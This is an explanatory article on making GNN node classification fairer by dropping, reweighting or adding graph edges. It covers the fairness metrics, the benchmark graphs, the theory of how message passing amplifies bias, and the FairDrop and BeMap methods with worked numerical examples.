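# Changing Graph Edges to Make Node Classification Fairer, and What It Costs in Accuracy

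## Graph neural networks and the measurement of group disparity

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). In a social network, for example, users are nodes and friendships are edges. GNNs are often used for node classification, which means predicting a label for each node, such as whether a borrower will default or which field a user works in, from the node's own features and those of nearby nodes.

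When the nodes are people, a GNN can treat social groups differently, for instance by predicting "good credit risk" more often for men than for women. Part of that difference comes from the edges, because people tend to link to others like themselves. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, give the example of young people befriending people of a similar age. Leaving group membership out of the features does not solve the problem, since a person's neighbours can reveal it. One line of research therefore tries to make the predictions fairer by removing edges, reducing their weight, or adding new ones. Judging whether this works, and how much accuracy it loses, requires knowing what an edge does inside the model and what the fairness metrics measure.

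### What an edge does inside the model

A GNN takes two tables as input. The feature matrix X has a row for each node and a column for each feature, such as age or payment history. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, and its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. Each node also has a label y and a sensitive attribute s, which defines the groups between which disparity is measured. In most of this literature, y and s are both binary. The model trains on the labels of some nodes and predicts the rest. The labelled share can be small. Dai and Wang trained on 500 labelled users in each of two social networks with more than 66,000 users.

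What sets a GNN apart from an ordinary neural network is message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current feature vectors of its neighbours, averages or sums them, and mixes the result with its own vector. After one layer a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two layers the neighbours of its neighbours as well. Fairness studies often build on the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it computes

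H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W )

H holds the current node vectors, one per row, and equals X in the first layer. I is the identity matrix; adding it to A gives every node an edge to itself, so that its update includes its own vector. D is a diagonal matrix of node degrees, where a node's degree is the sum of its row in A + I. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts and all nodes share. σ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and turn the output of the second into class probabilities.

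For a single node i the same update reads

hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ)) hⱼ W )

where the sum runs over i's neighbours and i itself. An edge acts through one number, the coefficient aᵢⱼ / √(dᵢ dⱼ), and nothing in the formula requires aᵢⱼ to be 0 or 1. Kipf and Welling allow A to be "binary or weighted". Setting aᵢⱼ to 0 deletes the edge, and setting it to 0.5 makes the neighbour count for less.

Weakening one edge strengthens the others, because the degrees change along with the weight. Suppose a node a has two neighbours, b and c, that have no other edges. Counting self-edges, a has degree 3 and the others have degree 2, so a mixes its own vector with coefficient 0.33 and each neighbour's with 0.41. Halving the weight of the edge to b lowers b's coefficient to 0.26, but raises c's to 0.45 and a's own to 0.40. Deleting the edge raises the coefficients of a and c to 0.5 each. Some designs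 avoid this by putting the weight outside the normalisation. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each incoming message by a factor αᵢⱼ and leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged.

### Edges within and across groups

A within-group edge joins two nodes with the same sensitive attribute, and a cross-group edge joins two nodes that differ in it. (Authors usually write "intra-group" and "inter-group", though *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning*, a 2021 paper, swaps the two terms.) The share of edges that are within-group edges is the sensitive homophily of the graph. Label homophily is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, write both as a count over the edge set E:

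sensitive homophily = (1/|E|) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ 1(sᵢ = sⱼ)

label homophily = (1/|E|) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ 1(yᵢ = yⱼ)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every edge counts towards both measures. That is the source of the difficulty with deleting edges: a within-group edge that carries group membership may also join two people with the same label, and message passing along such an edge helps the classifier.

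### Accuracy and gaps, computed once

For each node, the classifier produces a probability that the label is 1, and it predicts 1 if that probability is at least 0.5. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*. The table below shows ten invented loan applicants, with label 1 meaning a good risk.

| Applicant | Group s | True label y | Probability | Prediction |
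|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The classifier errs on D and G, so its accuracy is 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative nodes that the classifier labels positive. Of the five truly negative nodes (D, E, H, I and J), it labels only D positive, so the FPR is 20%. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of truly positive nodes that it labels positive, which is four out of five, or 80%. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, also 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is 80% too.

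AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the 0.5 threshold. It is the chance that a random positive node gets a higher probability than a random negative one. Only one of the 25 positive-negative pairs, G against D, is ranked in the wrong order, so AUC is 0.96. Papers report AUC and F1 next to accuracy partly because labels are often imbalanced. In one standard credit dataset, 78% of the nodes carry label 1, so a classifier that predicts 1 for every node is 78% accurate.

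The statistical parity gap compares how often each group gets a positive prediction:

ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

Group 0 gets four positives out of five and group 1 gets one out of five, so ΔSP = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Some papers write ΔDP, for demographic parity, and mean the same quantity. The equal opportunity gap makes the comparison only among people whose true label is positive:

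ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

All three good risks in group 0 get a positive prediction but only one of the two in group 1, so ΔEO = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Papers mostly report these gaps in percentage points, as 60 and 50. In their survey *Fairness in Graph Mining*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022) explain that ΔEO reflects the idea that a person who qualifies for the good outcome should not miss it because of group membership. They also describe a stricter criterion, equality of odds, which adds the requirement of equal false positive rates. The toy classifier also fails this criterion, with a false positive rate of 0.5 in group 0 and 0 in group 1.

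ΔSP and ΔEO can disagree. In the table's example, a perfect classifier would have ΔEO = 0 but ΔSP = 0.2, because three of the five people in group 0 are good risks and only two of the five in group 1 are. When the true rates differ between groups, a classifier can reach ΔSP = 0 only by making some wrong predictions. A small gap also doesn't show that a classifier is good, since one that gives everyone the same answer has no gap.

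Training needs a smoother quantity than ΔSP, which jumps whenever a probability crosses 0.5. The usual substitute is a parity penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the gap between the groups' average predictions. Lu and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities. In the table these averages are 0.64 and 0.36, so the penalty is 0.28, less than half of ΔSP. If D's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.49, the penalty falls only from 0.28 to 0.26, but ΔSP drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and accuracy rises to 90%. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues accept the probabilities as a substitute for the predictions because the threshold makes it difficult or impossible to link the two exactly.

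They also combine accuracy and ΔSP into one score, the distance from perfect accuracy and zero gap, √((1 − accuracy)² + ΔSP²). The toy classifier scores 0.63 (lower is better), or 0.41 after the change to D. A single score makes ranking easy, but using this one assumes that a point of accuracy matters as much as a point of parity, which is a value judgement.

### The standard test graphs

Seven graphs turn up again and again in this research.

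| Graph | Nodes | What an edge means | Sensitive attribute | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users of the Slovak social network Pokec | friendship on the site | region | working field |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users of the same network, from another province | friendship on the site | region | working field |
| NBA | 403 basketball players | relationship on Twitter | US or overseas nationality | salary above the median |
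| Credit | 30,000 credit card users | similar spending and payment patterns | age (25 or under, over 25) | default on payment |
| German | 1,000 clients of a German bank | similar credit accounts | gender | good or bad credit risk |
| Income | 14,821 people from the Adult census dataset | similar attributes | race | income above $50,000 |
| Bail (or Recidivism) | 18,876 defendants released on bail in US state courts, 1990–2009 | similar criminal records and demographics | race | bail or no bail |

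Only the first three have real social links. Dai and Wang built them from the Pokec network and from the players' Twitter accounts. The other four began as tables of people, and researchers added the edges afterwards.

The rule for German, Bail and Credit comes from Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, which introduced the fairness method NIFTY. They draw an edge between two people when the similarity of their features reaches a set fraction of the maximum (80% for German, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit). *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (2022) builds Income by a similar rule. The paper describes joining two people whose distance is *larger* than a threshold, which would link people who are unlike each other and is presumably a slip. Edges based on feature similarity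 repeat what the features already contain, and Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, doubt that graphs of this kind can test fairness methods properly.

Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same group. Jiang and colleagues report it for the three social graphs. For German, Bail and Credit, Qian and colleagues list the share of each edge type, and adding the within-group shares gives the sensitive homophily. Interpreting it requires a baseline, because when one group is much larger than the other, most edges fall within it even if nodes link at random. If a share p of the nodes is in one group, random linking gives a sensitive homophily of about p² + (1 − p)².

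| Graph | Sensitive homophily | Level under random linking |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 95% | 59% |
| Pokec-z | 95% | 54% |
| NBA | 72% | 61% |
| Credit | 96% | 84% |
| German | 80% | 57% |
| Bail | 52% | 50% |

Credit has the highest homophily, but much of it arises because nine in ten of its users belong to one age group. The edges in Bail are almost unrelated to race. Homophily also depends on which sensitive attribute is chosen. *FairSample* (2024) classes the two Pokec graphs as heterophilic, the opposite of homophilic, when the attribute is gender instead of region.

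The shares from Qian and colleagues also give label homophily, which is 59% in German, 74% in Credit and 78% in Bail. In German and Bail, a within-group edge is hardly more likely than a cross-group edge to join two nodes with the same label (59% against 58%, and 78% against 77%). The difference is somewhat larger in Credit, at 74% against about two thirds. By this simple count, within-group edges in these graphs are not an especially rich source of label information.

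Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the datasets have the same name. Some authors use much smaller Pokec graphs, with 7,659 and 6,185 nodes. *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021) gets these by keeping only users with complete region and working-field data and then taking the largest connected component. Agarwal and colleagues count about 1.4 million edges in Credit, while Lu and colleagues count 137,377. The measured gap for a plain GNN, trained only for accuracy, also varies. On Pokec-z, Dai and Wang found a ΔSP of 9.9 points for a GCN, while Qian and colleagues found 4.8.

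The rule for when to stop training also affects the results. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on German under three rules in use. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss gave 69.2% accuracy and a ΔSP of 8.2 points. Choosing the one with the highest validation AUC gave 61.6% accuracy and a ΔSP of 5.6 points. The third rule, which picks the fairest model among those above preset accuracy and AUC thresholds, gave 69.2% accuracy and a ΔSP of 2.6 points. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little unless the same paper ran both under one rule.

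### Where fairness can enter

Changing edges is one of several ways to reduce group disparity. A designer can also alter the features, for example by removing what correlates with the group, adjust the finished predictions, or change the training loss. The loss can include a parity penalty or an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from the node vectors while the classifier is trained to prevent this. Dai and Wang use both. Edge changes count as pre-processing when they happen once, before training, and as in-processing when the edges or their weights change during training. Many methods combine these approaches. Lu and colleagues weaken selected edges and also add a parity penalty, so a smaller gap in their results could come from either.

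## How edges carry group membership into predictions

*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks that differ only in whether they pass messages, to isolate how much message passing reveals about group membership.

### Predicting the group from the embeddings

Lin and colleagues compared two networks on Pokec-z, with region as the sensitive attribute. They used a two-layer GCN and a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that processes each node's features separately and ignores the edges. Both had the same layer sizes and activation function, and both were trained to predict the label from features that excluded region. Lin and colleagues then froze the first layer of each network and used its output for a node as that node's embedding, the vector that represents the node inside the network. Finally, they trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple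 linear model, to predict each node's region from its embedding. If this simple model can recover the region, the later layers of the network can use it too.

The region classifier found nothing useful in the MLP's embeddings and put every node in the majority region, even minority-region nodes whose neighbours were all in the minority region too. With the GCN's embeddings, it was much more accurate for nodes with mostly minority-region neighbours. Most users of Pokec-z live in the same region as most of their friends, so an embedding that reflects the friends' region usually reveals the user's own.

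Logistic regression finds only linear patterns, so it may have missed regional information in the MLP's embeddings. The experiment also measures how well region can be predicted from an embedding, not ΔSP, and it covers only one graph, in which 95% of edges are within groups. However, *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) reports supporting evidence from artificial graphs. In those with high sensitive homophily, message passing exaggerated the sensitive attribute even when the features were very noisy.

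### Why averaging separates the groups

Each edge pulls the vectors of its two nodes together. Jiang and colleagues make this precise by relying on earlier proofs that one GCN averaging step is one step of gradient descent on the quantity

Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ‖ fᵢ/√(dᵢ+1) − fⱼ/√(dⱼ+1) ‖²

where the sum runs over the edges, fᵢ is the vector of node i and dᵢ is its number of neighbours. The step reduces the differences between linked nodes. If most links join members of the same group, the members of each group become more alike.

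Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Assigning each person to the group with the nearer mean is right 69% of the time. Suppose each person's value is then replaced with the average over that person and ten neighbours, all from the same group. Averaging reduces the individual variation, so the standard deviation falls to 0.30 while the means stay at 0 and 1. The same rule is now right 95% of the time.

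Cross-group neighbours have the opposite effect, because they pull the two means towards each other. The groups become easier or harder to tell apart depending on which effect is larger.

### The condition for amplification

Jiang and colleagues derived a condition under which the first effect dominates. Their theorem concerns a random graph with two groups of n₁ and n₂ nodes. Edges are independent and occur with probability p between nodes in the same group and q between nodes in different groups. The features in each group follow a normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The network performs one averaging step, with self-edges but without trained weights or a nonlinear function.

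The expected number of nodes in a node's average, including the node itself, is

ζ₁ = (n₁ − 1)p + 1 + n₂q for group 1

ζ₂ = (n₂ − 1)p + 1 + n₁q for group 2

The share of that average that comes from group 1 is

ν₁ = ((n₁ − 1)p + 1) / ζ₁ for a node in group 1

ν₂ = n₁q / ζ₂ for a node in group 2

After averaging, the mean of group 1 is ν₁μ₁ + (1 − ν₁)μ₂, and the mean of group 2 is ν₂μ₁ + (1 − ν₂)μ₂. The difference between them is (ν₁ − ν₂)(μ₁ − μ₂), so the means have moved closer by the factor ν₁ − ν₂. The covariance has shrunk from Σ to Σ/ζ₁ in group 1 and Σ/ζ₂ in group 2. How easily one can tell the groups apart depends on the squared distance between the means relative to the variance. Averaging multiplies the squared distance by (ν₁ − ν₂)² and divides the variance by ζ. Bias therefore grows if

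(ν₁ − ν₂)² · min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1

These formulas follow the derivation in the paper's appendix. The theorem as stated in the main text contains misprints, including a division by an undefined ζ₀, and the appendix has a small slip in ν₂. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the paper, omits the theorem, so it contains no corrected statement.

Jiang and colleagues measure bias with an upper bound on the mutual information between the features and group membership, because they could not compute the mutual information exactly. Mutual information measures how much the features reveal about the group. It is zero when they reveal nothing, and its maximum for two groups of equal size is ln 2, about 0.69, when they reveal the group completely.

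### A worked example

The example graph has 1,000 nodes in two equal groups, with about ten neighbours per node. The last three rows of the table use the single feature from above, whose group means are one standard deviation apart. The largest possible ΔSP is the largest gap any rule using only this feature could produce.

| | Before averaging | After, p = 0.019 and q = 0.001 | After, p = 0.012 and q = 0.008 |
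|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive homophily | – | 95% | 60% |
| ζ (same for both groups) | – | 10.98 | 10.99 |
| ν₁ | – | 0.954 | 0.636 |
| ν₂ | – | 0.046 | 0.364 |
| (ν₁ − ν₂)² · ζ | – | 9.07 | 0.81 |
| Bound on mutual information | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of predicting the group | 69% | 93% | 67% |
| Largest possible ΔSP | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

In the first graph, a node in group 1 averages over 499 × 0.019 + 1 = 10.48 nodes from its own group and 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 from the other. That gives ν₁ = 10.48/10.98 = 0.954 and, by symmetry, ν₂ = 0.046. The condition requires a value above 1, and here the value is 0.909² × 10.98 = 9.07, so averaging amplifies the bias. In the second graph, averaging shrinks the gap between the means to 0.27 of its original size, and the spread does not shrink quite enough to compensate. The value is 0.81, so the condition fails and averaging makes the groups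 slightly harder to tell apart.

For two large equal groups with k neighbours per node and sensitive homophily h, the left side of the condition simplifies to about

(k(2h − 1) + 1)² / (k + 1)

At a homophily of 75% or more, this exceeds 1 for any number of neighbours. At 60%, it does so only when nodes have more than 15 neighbours, and at 52%, the level in the Bail graph, only when they have more than about 575. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that bias grows more easily in larger and denser graphs. The reason in both cases is that each node averages over more neighbours.

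The same calculation for two of the social graphs suggests amplification in both, though much less in NBA. *FairSample* lists 882,765 edges for Pokec-z and 16,570 for NBA. The levels of homophily expected under random linking imply group sizes of roughly 64% and 36% in Pokec-z and 73% and 27% in NBA. With these sizes, the condition comes to between 8 and 15 for Pokec-z and between 1.7 and 3 for NBA, depending on whether the edge totals count each friendship once or twice.

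Unequal groups weaken the effect. For example, a random graph could have Credit's homophily of 96% but 900 nodes in one group, 100 in the other and ten neighbours per node on average. Members of the small group would then have about 2.0 neighbours in the other group and 1.2 in their own, because the other group is so much larger. The condition comes to only 1.04, compared with 9 for equal groups at almost the same homophily. The minority can therefore have quite mixed neighbourhoods even when a high share of all edges are within-group.

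### What the condition does and does not establish

The condition is sufficient for bias to grow but not necessary, because the proof drops a term. That term matters when one group's nodes have more neighbours than the other's. Averaging then shrinks the two groups' spreads by different amounts, and the difference in spread is another clue to a node's group. With equal groups the term is zero and the condition is exact, which is why bias falls in the second example.

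A higher bound on mutual information also does not guarantee a higher ΔSP. For the first graph in the table, the largest possible ΔSP rises from 0.38 to 0.87, but the actual ΔSP can be anywhere from zero to that limit, depending on how much the label classifier relies on the direction in which the groups differ. If that direction is unrelated to the label, using it does little to reduce the training loss.

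*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* gives some evidence that smoothing widens the gap in predictions between groups, measured by ΔSP. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of smoothing in their network, FMP, which also contains a step that reduces bias. Stronger smoothing usually raised both ΔSP and accuracy on Pokec-n and Pokec-z, but on NBA it usually raised ΔSP and lowered accuracy. They attribute the opposite effects on accuracy to differences in label homophily, since averaging over neighbours with other labels blurs a node's own label.

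The random-graph model also differs from real graphs in two important ways. First, it assumes that links within a group don't depend on the nodes' features. People often link to others who resemble them in more than group membership, and averaging similar values removes less variation than averaging independent ones, so ζ overstates how much the spread shrinks. The German, Bail and Credit graphs violate the assumption by construction, because their edges connect similar nodes.

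Second, the derivation uses expected numbers of neighbours, which gives every node in a group the same mix of neighbours. In real graphs the mix varies from node to node, and a single homophily figure hides this variation. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) treats nodes with an unusual mix as a case of out-of-distribution prediction, in which a model faces data unlike most of its training data, and shows that the local level of homophily can change predictions for different groups. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026), which studies the prediction of missing links rather than node labels, argues more broadly that research on structural bias relies too heavily on homophily.

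### Balanced and unbalanced neighbourhoods

Lin and colleagues approached the question through each node's neighbourhood. They assume that every embedding splits into a fair part and a "bias residual", which accounts for the unfairness in the predictions. They define bias as the reciprocal of the average squared distance between a node's residual and the centre of its group's residuals. The closer the residuals lie to that centre, the more precisely they indicate the group.

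Lin and colleagues' first theorem covers a linear GCN, one without the nonlinear function, in which each node takes a plain average over itself and its neighbours. Each layer multiplies the average squared distance by the average of 1/d, where d is a node's degree. If every node has degree 10, the average squared distance falls to a tenth in one layer. The inequality printed next to the theorem points the wrong way, since by their definition a smaller distance means a larger bias. They conclude that message passing amplifies bias when neighbourhoods are unbalanced, and more so when nodes have many neighbours.

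Lin and colleagues' theorem assumes that the group centres stay fixed during message passing, but this conflicts with its random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. A node's neighbours in such a graph are a random mix of both groups, so averaging pulls both centres towards the overall mean. For 1,000 nodes in two equal groups with p = q = 0.01, Jiang and colleagues' condition comes to 0.09, which means that averaging makes the groups much harder to tell apart. The theorem better describes a graph like Pokec-z, where nearly all of a node's neighbours share its group and the centres barely move.

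A second result gives a clear target for changing edges. After averaging, the two groups have the same mean if every node has the same ratio of group 0 to group 1 in its neighbourhood, counting the node itself. Suppose again that a feature averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. If each node averages over eight members of its own group and two of the other, the group means become 0.2 and 0.8. With five of each, both means become 0.5. An uneven ratio also works. If every node averages over seven members of group 0 and three of group 1, both means become 0.3.

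Lin and colleagues chose an even split because extreme ratios would require deleting many edges, which would hurt accuracy. They proved that, with an even split and at least four nodes in each neighbourhood, message passing draws the residuals towards the shared centre. Averaging then helps fairness because it makes all nodes more alike, not just those in the same group. Their method, BeMap, samples neighbours to get close to this balance.

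### Three sources of the parity gap

Neither result addresses the trained weights, which turn embeddings into predictions. *FairSample* includes them, in a bound on the gap between the groups' average logits. A logit is the number that a classifier computes for a class before converting it into a probability. The bound holds for linear GCNs in which each node takes a plain average. For two groups it reads

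gap ≤ ‖W‖ · ( |β₁₁ − β₂₁| · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2√m · δ )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ‖W‖ is the most by which the weights can stretch a vector.
- β₁₁ is the average probability that a random walk along the edges starting in group 1 ends in group 1. The walk has as many steps as the network has layers.
- β₂₁ is the same probability for a walk that starts in group 2 and ends in group 1.
- μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' mean feature vectors, and m is the number of features.
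- δ is the largest deviation of any node from its group's mean in any feature.

*FairSample* identifies three sources of unfairness from this bound. Structure bias, |β₁₁ − β₂₁|, is how much a walk's endpoint depends on its starting group. Feature bias, ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖, is the distance between the groups' average features. The third source is the model weights, W.

In a one-layer network, β₁₁ and β₂₁ correspond to ν₁ and ν₂ in Jiang and colleagues' theorem. Structure bias is therefore about 0.91 in the first graph of the worked example and 0.27 in the second. With two layers, these figures are roughly squared, to 0.83 and 0.07. Most of the feature gap remains after several layers in a strongly homophilic graph but disappears quickly in a mixed one.

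Structure bias and feature bias multiply each other, so removing either one removes their joint contribution. *FairSIN* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much a node's representation reveals about its group. It finds that message passing makes the representation reveal more when neighbours are more likely to share the node's group. To reduce this, it proposes either changing the edges until same-group and other-group neighbours are about equally likely, or changing the features before message passing.

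Whether a neighbourhood is balanced depends on whether the node itself is counted. *FairSample* calls for equal numbers of neighbours from each group and does not count the node, while Lin and colleagues do. A node with five neighbours from each group still averages over six members of its own group, including itself, and five of the other, so its structure bias in a single layer is 6/11 − 5/11, or about 0.09.

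Perfect balance would still not guarantee a gap of zero, because of the δ term. Edges may connect one group to unrepresentative members of both groups. Suppose men and women have the same income distribution and everyone has equal numbers of male and female neighbours. If the men's neighbours are all rich and the women's are all poor, structure bias and feature bias are both zero, but averaging still gives men a much higher income value than women.

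The bound also ignores how much individuals vary within each group. In a network with no edges, every walk stays where it started, so β₁₁ = 1, β₂₁ = 0 and structure bias takes its highest value. By this measure, message passing can only shrink the gap between group averages. It can still amplify bias in predictions, because these also depend on the variation within each group. In the first graph of the worked example, averaging brings the group means closer, from 1 to 0.91 apart, but removes most of the individual variation. Nearly everyone in one group then falls on the same side of a cut-off halfway between the means, which raises ΔSP from 0.38 to 0.87.

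Deleting within-group edges lowers structure bias only if the node still has cross-group neighbours to balance its own group. If all of a node's neighbours belong to its own group, their average reflects only that group, however many edges are deleted. Deletion can only make the average noisier, which hides the group somewhat but may also hide the label. This is why *FairSample* adds cross-group edges before it samples neighbours.

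Changing edges acts directly on only one of the three sources, structure bias. It leaves the features as they are, including any that stand in for the group, such as a postcode. It also does not constrain the weights, so if new edges halve the structure bias but training on them doubles the weights, the product of the two is unchanged. *FairSample* therefore adds a parity penalty to the training loss to address the features and the weights.

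## Dropping or down-weighting edges by a fixed rule

The simplest way to lower structure bias is to weaken within-group edges by a rule fixed before training. The rule uses group labels and sometimes simple counts on the graph, and training adjusts only the network's usual weights. FairDrop applies the same pair of probabilities to the whole graph, BeMap sets a quota for each node, and SF-GNN targets the within-group edges that its designers expect to do the most harm.

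### FairDrop: one survival rate for each edge type

FairDrop builds on edge dropout, a standard technique that deletes random edges in each epoch (one pass through the training data) so that the network does not overfit to them. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, biased the random choice against within-group edges. The method works as follows:

1. Build a mask, a table with the same layout as the adjacency matrix, whose entry mᵢⱼ is 1 if sᵢ ≠ sⱼ and 0 if the two nodes share a group.
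2. In each epoch, randomise the mask. Every entry keeps its value with probability 1/2 + δ and flips with probability 1/2 − δ, where δ is a setting between 0 and 1/2.
3. Multiply the randomised mask and the adjacency matrix entry by entry, and train on the result. An edge survives only where the randomised mask has a 1.

A cross-group edge starts with a 1, so it survives with probability 1/2 + δ. A within-group edge starts with a 0 and survives only if its entry flips, which happens with probability 1/2 − δ. When δ = 0, the two rates are equal, and FairDrop is ordinary dropout that removes half of the edges on average. When δ = 1/2, it deletes every within-group edge and keeps every cross-group edge.

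Take a node with nine within-group neighbours and one cross-group neighbour. The table shows how many of its ten edges survive on average.

| Setting | Within-group edges left | Cross-group edges left | Total | Cross-group share | Amplification value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 7.4 |
| δ = 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 4.2 |
| δ = 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 25% | 1.6 |
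| δ = 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.4 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The last column gives the left side of Jiang and colleagues' amplification condition for a graph of two equal groups in which every node has this neighbourhood. For w within-group and c cross-group neighbours, this equals (w + 1 − c)² / (w + c + 1), where the 1 counts the node itself. When the value is above 1, averaging makes the groups easier to tell apart.

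Unbiased dropout leaves the mix of neighbours unchanged, but it still lowers the value from 7.4 to 4.2 because each node averages over fewer others. Part of any improvement from FairDrop may therefore come from having fewer edges, not from the choice of which ones to drop.

Dropping edges can also lower accuracy, because it leaves the node with fewer vectors to average. At δ = 0.4 it averages about 2.8 vectors, including its own, instead of 11. If the neighbours' values vary independently, the spread of that average roughly doubles, from 0.30 to 0.60 of a single vector's spread. Smoothing helps the label classifier by removing this kind of variation.

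The node's neighbours also vary widely between epochs, which the averages in the table don't show. At δ = 0.25, the node has no cross-group neighbour in a quarter of epochs. At δ = 0.4, it loses all nine within-group neighbours in 39% of epochs and has no neighbours at all in about 4%.

A single δ cannot suit every node. A node with five neighbours from each group is already balanced, but at δ = 0.4 it keeps on average 0.5 within-group edges and 4.5 cross-group edges, making its expected neighbourhood 90% cross-group. A node with only within-group neighbours stays at 0% cross-group at any δ.

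Strong segregation makes the trade-off worse. If a share c of a node's edges are cross-group, bringing that share to one half requires δ = 1/2 − c, which keeps a fraction 2c(1 − c) of the edges. About 5% of edges in the Pokec graphs are cross-group, so an average node would need δ = 0.45 and would keep fewer than one edge in ten. With δ = 0.25, it would keep 28% of its edges, and only 14% of those would be cross-group.

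FairDrop needs to know the group of every node that has an edge, but it needs no task labels. It makes one random draw per edge in each epoch, which takes almost the same computation as ordinary dropout. It works unchanged for attributes with more than two values, because the mask depends only on whether two nodes' groups match. For several attributes at once, Spinelli and colleagues suggest building a mask for each and alternating the masks during training, though they concede this may be sub-optimal.

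The FairDrop paper describes the method as a change to the training data. Ordinary dropout is normally switched off when the trained network makes its predictions. If FairDrop is too, the node in the example again averages over all ten neighbours, and any gain in fairness has to come from the weights learned on the altered graphs.

Spinelli and colleagues tested FairDrop on node embeddings and on link prediction, where the model guesses which pairs of nodes have an edge. *Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023) later introduced a version for link prediction that learns which edges to drop. The evidence on FairDrop in node classification comes from other researchers' papers, including the one that introduced BeMap.

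### BeMap: a balanced sample for each node

Lin and colleagues object that FairDrop cannot guarantee a balanced neighbourhood. BeMap aims to balance each neighbourhood directly by sampling equal numbers from the two groups, counting the node itself. After a preparatory step, it repeats two steps in every epoch.

Before training, BeMap gives every node a balance score:

balanceᵢ = 1 / ( |n₀ − n₁| + 1 )

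Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of nodes from each group within two hops of node i, for a network with two layers. The added 1 is a setting that prevents division by zero. A node's score is 1 if the two groups are equally common around it, and 1/10 if one group has nine more members than the other.

In each epoch, BeMap then draws a new neighbourhood for every node:

- If the node and its neighbours include both groups, BeMap drops members of the larger group until the numbers are equal. It draws the neighbours to keep with probabilities proportional to their balance scores.
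- If they all belong to one group, it keeps max{4, n/4} of the node's n neighbours, drawn in the same way.

Finally, the network passes messages over the sampled edges, using the same sample in every layer, and updates its weights.

The score matters because balancing only the direct neighbours would still let in group information from the second hop if those neighbours have segregated surroundings. However, it uses the raw difference between group sizes, not their ratio. A neighbour with only three people nearby, all from one group, scores 1/4, while one with 60 people from one group and 40 from the other nearby scores only 1/21, although its surroundings are far more mixed.

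For the node with nine within-group neighbours and one cross-group neighbour, the count is ten against one, including the node itself. To balance the groups, BeMap keeps only the node itself and the cross-group neighbour. It drops all nine within-group edges, the same outcome as FairDrop with δ = 1/2. The resulting sample of two is smaller than the four nodes that Lin and colleagues' theorem on balanced message passing requires, but their rule puts balance ahead of size when a node cannot meet both conditions. For a node with six within-group and four cross-group neighbours, BeMap keeps three of the six and all four of the others, so seven of the ten edges remain.

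BeMap does not balance the neighbourhood of a node with no cross-group neighbours. If the node has ten neighbours from its own group, BeMap keeps four of them, which only makes the average noisier. With the single feature used earlier, a simple rule would still guess the node's group correctly about 87% of the time, down from 95% with all ten neighbours.

The table gives Lin and colleagues' results for a plain GCN, FairDrop and the version of BeMap that takes plain averages. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

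| Graph | Method | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.6 | 76.4 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Pokec-z | FairDrop | 67.5 | 73.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Pokec-z | BeMap | 68.9 | 72.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
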